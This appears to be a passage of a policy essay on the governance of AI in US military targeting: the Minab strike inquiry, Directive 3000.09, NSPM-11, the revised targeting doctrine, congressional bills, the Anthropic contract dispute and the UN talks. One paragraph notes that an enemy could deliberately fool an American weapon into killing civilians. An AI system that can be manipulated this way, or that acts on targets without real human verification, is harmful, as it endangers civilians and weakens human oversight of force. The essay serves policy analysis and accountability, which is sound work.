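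Congress has mainly been trying to get the report. The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but it delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That review could be especially useful because the reported failures began with the intelligence. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the findings. Lawmakers demanded their release again on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

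By October, the report had been nearly complete for months, according to officials, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit it within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so the 30 days might not start for a long time.

In November, Representative Thomas Massie filed eight impeachment charges against Hegseth, including one for ignoring laws meant to minimize civilian casualties, according to Canal 12's *Buscan juicio político contra secretario de defensa de Estados Unidos*. Hegseth says his operations were legal. Impeachment could remove him from office, but it wouldn't establish who made the error in Minab. As of November 22, the Pentagon had not given a cause for the strike, according to 72news.ru, a Russian outlet summarizing an article in The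 Atlantic.

Congress also took up the broader problem at a hearing in Washington on September 16, where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The critics' concern about speed fits part of the Minab account, but slowing down would have helped only if officers had used the extra time to look at recent images or ask other analysts, rather than to reread the database entry.

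### The missing records from Iraq

The US military has said it could not determine whether it used AI in strikes in Iraq in 2024. In February of that year, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg that computer vision was helping to find targets in the region, including for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The military could therefore describe its general use of AI but not say whether AI had contributed to particular attacks.

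This doesn't mean the strikes were unlawful or that AI caused any mistakes. An army can be responsible for failing to verify a target whether or not it used software. But without a record of the software's role, investigators can't tell whether the same classifier has contributed to several wrongful attacks, or check an officer's claim that a score or label was misleading.

A useful record would identify the software that first flagged the target, including its version. It would save the score the software gave the target, the images and their dates, and what the reviewer opened before approving the strike. It should also cover targets the reviewer rejected, so that investigators can see whether refusing was a real option.

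Such a record could clear an officer as well as incriminate one. If it showed that the officer was shown an old, undated image, asked for a newer one and was refused, investigators would have good reason to question the person who refused.

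## Where rules and contracts draw the line

Most of the law that would apply to the farmer's death governs individual attacks. Governments also make rules about which systems an army may build, test and switch on, and companies attach conditions to the software they sell. The people who write these rules have mostly been thinking about weapons, so many of the rules don't cover software that proposes a truck as a target and waits for an officer to approve the strike.

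### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and applies to weapons from design to use in combat.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further input counts as autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only an individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected.

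A specific target group has to be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks. The definition explicitly excludes classes, even a single model of tank, though Just Security only infers from the examples that a broad class like "any armored vehicle" might not qualify. A drone is semi-autonomous if it hits one of six trucks that an operator picked out in a yard, but autonomous if the operator loads the profile "ammunition truck" and sends it to look for one. The definition doesn't mention limits of place or time, so "every truck on this road tonight" is as hard to classify under it as under the UN draft.

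The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters for decision support, because a program on a headquarters server that ranks trucks and sends the list to an officer is probably not a weapon system. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes finding potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritizing the ones the operator selects. The directive therefore covers a truck classifier inside a drone's fire control system, but probably not the same classifier on the server, even if an officer approves every strike in both cases.

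Software like the Maven Smart System makes this distinction hard to apply, since a user can see a yellow box on a map and order a strike from the same screen. The directive doesn't specify how closely software must be connected to a launcher before the two count as one weapon system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known rule requires both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a unit uses the weapon.

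The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for Congress, explains that the rule doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people assume it does. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, after which it can operate autonomously. The commander on the river who chose the type of truck, the road and the hour could therefore have exercised appropriate judgment without knowing that the farmer's truck existed.

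The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Just Security interprets the policy directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorize offensive ones, and knew of no reports to the contrary in July 2026. Both can be right, because the directive allows such weapons if senior officials approve them, and they may not have approved any.

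A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show trained operators what the system will do and how to switch it off.

Developers must also minimize failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk. This is reasonable, since a weapon with the lowest possible risk would never fire and so would be useless. But the directive gives no number for the acceptable level, so somebody still has to choose it.

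Many campaigners would prefer a standard of meaningful human control, which requires human control over force to be real and not only formal. That phrase also has several definitions and, according to Just Security, is just as ambiguous. Switching phrases would not by itself determine how long an officer must examine a potential target.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it. The officials check the test results or test plans, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. If developers substantially change the algorithms or the intended targets or operating environment, the weapon may need both approvals again.

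The senior review is a serious check, but it has large exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones, if they target equipment, not people. Patriot would probably be exempt in both modes, as a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode and as a supervised base defense in auto-fire mode. A system like the one that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 could therefore avoid the review today, though the directive's testing and training requirements would still apply.

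The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirement for human judgment still applies.

For some drones, the approval rules may be the main thing keeping a person in the loop. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Under the directive, commanders may not switch a semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous use without the required approval. The switch wouldn't require new hardware on the Altius, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a unit had made it.

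### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The update is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That is little indication of whether the rules will become looser or stricter, because a commander can give a weapon a great deal of freedom through an ordinary chain of command.

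The memorandum also includes a sentence making commanders and agency heads accountable for certain obligations as AI develops. That sentence follows a passage on civil liberties and surveillance and refers to the privacy of American citizens, so it does not establish who is accountable when an attack wrongly kills a family in a truck abroad.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with objections and six questions (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment, leading to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He pointed to the 90-day deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

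He also warned that an enemy could deliberately fool an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Even a weapon with an excellent test record could be vulnerable, because the enemy would be looking for the rare conditions in which it fails.

Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations" from decision support systems, and who was working on the risk these systems pose to civilians. He had noticed a gap in coverage, since the 2023 directive mostly left both problems to other policies. But he hadn't seen the update when he wrote, so his letter isn't evidence that the Pentagon weakened anything.

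The deadline fell on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, and there is no reliable public account of the contents of any revision. Officials may have missed the deadline or kept the new text private. Until they publish a revision, the 2023 version is the best guide to US policy, though it may no longer be in force.

### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already changed another document that does apply to decision support: its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. Officials approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and described it in June, in an article NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the latest public version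 dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

How much would change depends on what counts as an action. Software might open a target file on a truck or start an attack on it, and both could be described as AI initiating an action with human monitoring. But only the attack would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, because it would continue if the person monitoring it fainted. The target file would not lead to a strike unless a person acted on it.

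The passages Bloomberg quotes don't fully support its description of the doctrine as the most explicit sign yet that the Pentagon is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. The chapter describes what the military may need in the future, and the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whichever automated tools they use. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

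A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The claim about selecting is harder to understand than the one about striking. Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and software that reportedly suggested hundreds of targets in Iran was doing at least part of that. The official may have meant only that software doesn't give the final approval.

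The doctrine also suggests that AI could quickly check data by comparing it across several platforms. This would help if the platforms had collected their data independently. If three had copied the same outdated entry about a military compound, their agreement would make the entry look more reliable without adding any evidence. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they would like software to check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have helped in Minab.

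### What Congress has proposed

Congress could turn some of these policies into law, which a defense secretary couldn't rewrite alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill on June 10. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

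The bill would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. The system would have to send them enough data to monitor it. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

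Liang reports that the committee largely endorses autonomous weapons. But the requirements for supervision and intervention would be hard to meet once a munition loses its radio link, which is when many armies find autonomy most attractive. The Pentagon might argue that a built-in time limit is enough. If Congress accepted that, the requirement for human intervention would be much weaker.

The record-keeping rule could be the most useful part for investigators, because it might help them avoid the kind of uncertainty that surrounds AI's role in the 2024 strikes in Iraq. A learned classifier's "logic" would be harder to record than its score.

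The bill's reach into decision support is less clear. Liang describes its rules as covering autonomous weapons and military AI, which could include a program that ranks targets, but a requirement for manual takeover makes much more sense for a weapon than for such a program.

The House version is generally shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it contains the clearest language on support software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision that would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. It names target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. The provision would cover the ranked list of trucks even if no one connected it to a launcher.

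Neither text was law in early October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the final defense bill as unsettled. By then Hegseth had ordered the department to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The Army planned to speed up its work on autonomous systems, including some that fire weapons, and to field them by fiscal 2028.

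### How well the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

If the House provision passes, the Pentagon will write the guidelines, so its record with earlier guidelines is relevant. Its 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. These tenets do apply to support software. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the projects' uses included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

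Most of the project teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But officials from four of the ten said their projects' requirements didn't align with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Such monitoring would let an army discover, for example, that a classifier had started to fail in snow.

The review covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it doesn't show that 40% of all Pentagon AI projects ignore the tenets. By February 2026, the Pentagon had filled three of the ten positions it authorized in 2023 for the group that helps teach the guidelines. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

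Even binding rules need people to enforce them. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military used in Maven, excluded two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of people in the United States. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its exclusions. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that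 the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

NDTV's article gives two reasons for Anthropic's position on weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company maintained that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better test results could resolve the concern about reliability, but the argument for leaving the final decision to humans applies even if the model makes fewer mistakes than a person.

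A good argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces operate within the law. A private supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has power over national defense but doesn't answer to voters. Commanders also can't rely on software that its maker might withdraw during a war. NSPM-11 addresses that worry. The Next Web reports that the memorandum stops companies from unilaterally withdrawing a model the military is already using, even over safety concerns. It also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

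The "any lawful use" standard is weak because the law doesn't set a required level of accuracy for AI. It requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and whether relying on a particular model is reasonable depends on how often the model is wrong. The company that built the model may know its error rate better than the officer using it. If a supplier believes its model is unfit for some task and the contract doesn't let it refuse, the military needs its own testers to find the problem. The planned cut to the testing office makes this harder.

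The dispute also covered a narrower set of uses than it seemed from the headlines, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows a model to nominate targets. Claude's reported work on target lists in Iran was compatible with Anthropic's exclusion of such weapons as long as people made the final decisions, even if they approved every nomination without opening a file.

Anthropic could also have excluded target nomination or required a minimum level of human review. It would have struggled to check compliance on a classified network, but that is also true of the exclusion it chose. The outcome of the dispute therefore matters less to someone on a target list than how carefully an officer reads the file.

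### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without approving the formal negotiations on a legally binding agreement that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed. Instead, the expert group received its two-year mandate, which also lets it recommend whether the new instrument should be binding, Anews reports.

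About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. In October, 163 countries had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention under which the Geneva talks were held works by consensus, so one country can block a new measure.

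Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The group's task is now to develop an instrument, which is progress, but it could spend two years on a text that no country has to obey. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, without the consensus rule. They would probably finish sooner, but the treaty wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, which might include several whose armies are among the most likely to use the weapons.

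Even a strict treaty might not cover decision-support systems. Both the expert group's June draft and the ICRC's proposal deal with autonomous weapons, so an officer could still spend 20 seconds approving each name on a machine-ranked list, unless other rules prevented it. The existing law on verifying targets would still apply.

### Rules for software that only proposes targets

The texts differ in what sets them off. Some apply when a machine is a weapon, and others when it influences a decision.

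| Text | What it covers | What it asks of people | Does it reach software that only proposes targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" judgment over force | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | How US forces choose targets | Responsibility for following the law, and caution about relying on AI | Yes |
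| Responsible AI memo (2021) | Pentagon AI projects | Oversight, verification and monitoring | Yes, as guidance |
| Senate bill | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Supervision, power to intervene, records | Possibly |
| House provision | AI that influences decisions on force | Whatever the Pentagon's guidelines require | Yes |
| Anthropic's weapons exclusion | Fully autonomous weapons | The final decision to use force | No |
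| UN draft (June 2026) | Autonomous weapons | Determining the specific target, for a system to fall outside the definition | No, if people do this |

One way to close the gap is to treat targeting software as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The army would then have to test the truck classifier in realistic conditions, train people to use it and complete a legal review, even if it ran on a server far from any launcher.

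Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. If the Pentagon defined Maven as a weapon system but officers still selected every target, it would probably be semi-autonomous, and the three senior officials wouldn't have to review it. To require their review, the Pentagon would need to change the exemption as well as the definition. It would also have to decide which parts of the program count as the weapon, since many of its 100,000 users may never work on a target.

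Governments could instead write separate rules for decision support, as the House provision would require, to address mistakes that are more likely when people and software work together. These rules could require fresh images of any building on a target list, caps on nominations, or tests with planted errors. Rules for autonomous weapons don't usually cover these measures, because nobody reviews a list when those weapons select targets. Similarly, according to Just Security, AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander don't fit clearly into any of the Pentagon's weapon categories.

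Separate rules for support systems and weapons would create a new boundary to argue about. An army could move a system from one set of rules to the other by changing how it connects the software to a launcher. If one set was much easier to satisfy, developers would have a reason to design for it.

The remaining approach attaches duties to each task, whatever kind of machine is used. Someone would have to establish that the truck is a military objective, check that the information is recent and record how they did both. The duty to verify targets already works in roughly this way, and the Senate's record-keeping rule could support it. An army couldn't avoid these duties by relabelling its software or adding an approval button.

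This approach depends heavily on how precisely people write the duties. A duty to "exercise appropriate judgment about the truck" would still leave the officer to decide in 20 seconds from a score of 0.87. An officer can follow a rule such as "Do not approve the strike until you have seen an image taken within the last hour", and an investigator can check whether they did. That rule would be wrong in some cases, such as when the truck is about to fire rockets and the latest image is 70 minutes old, so it would need an exception and someone with the authority to use it.
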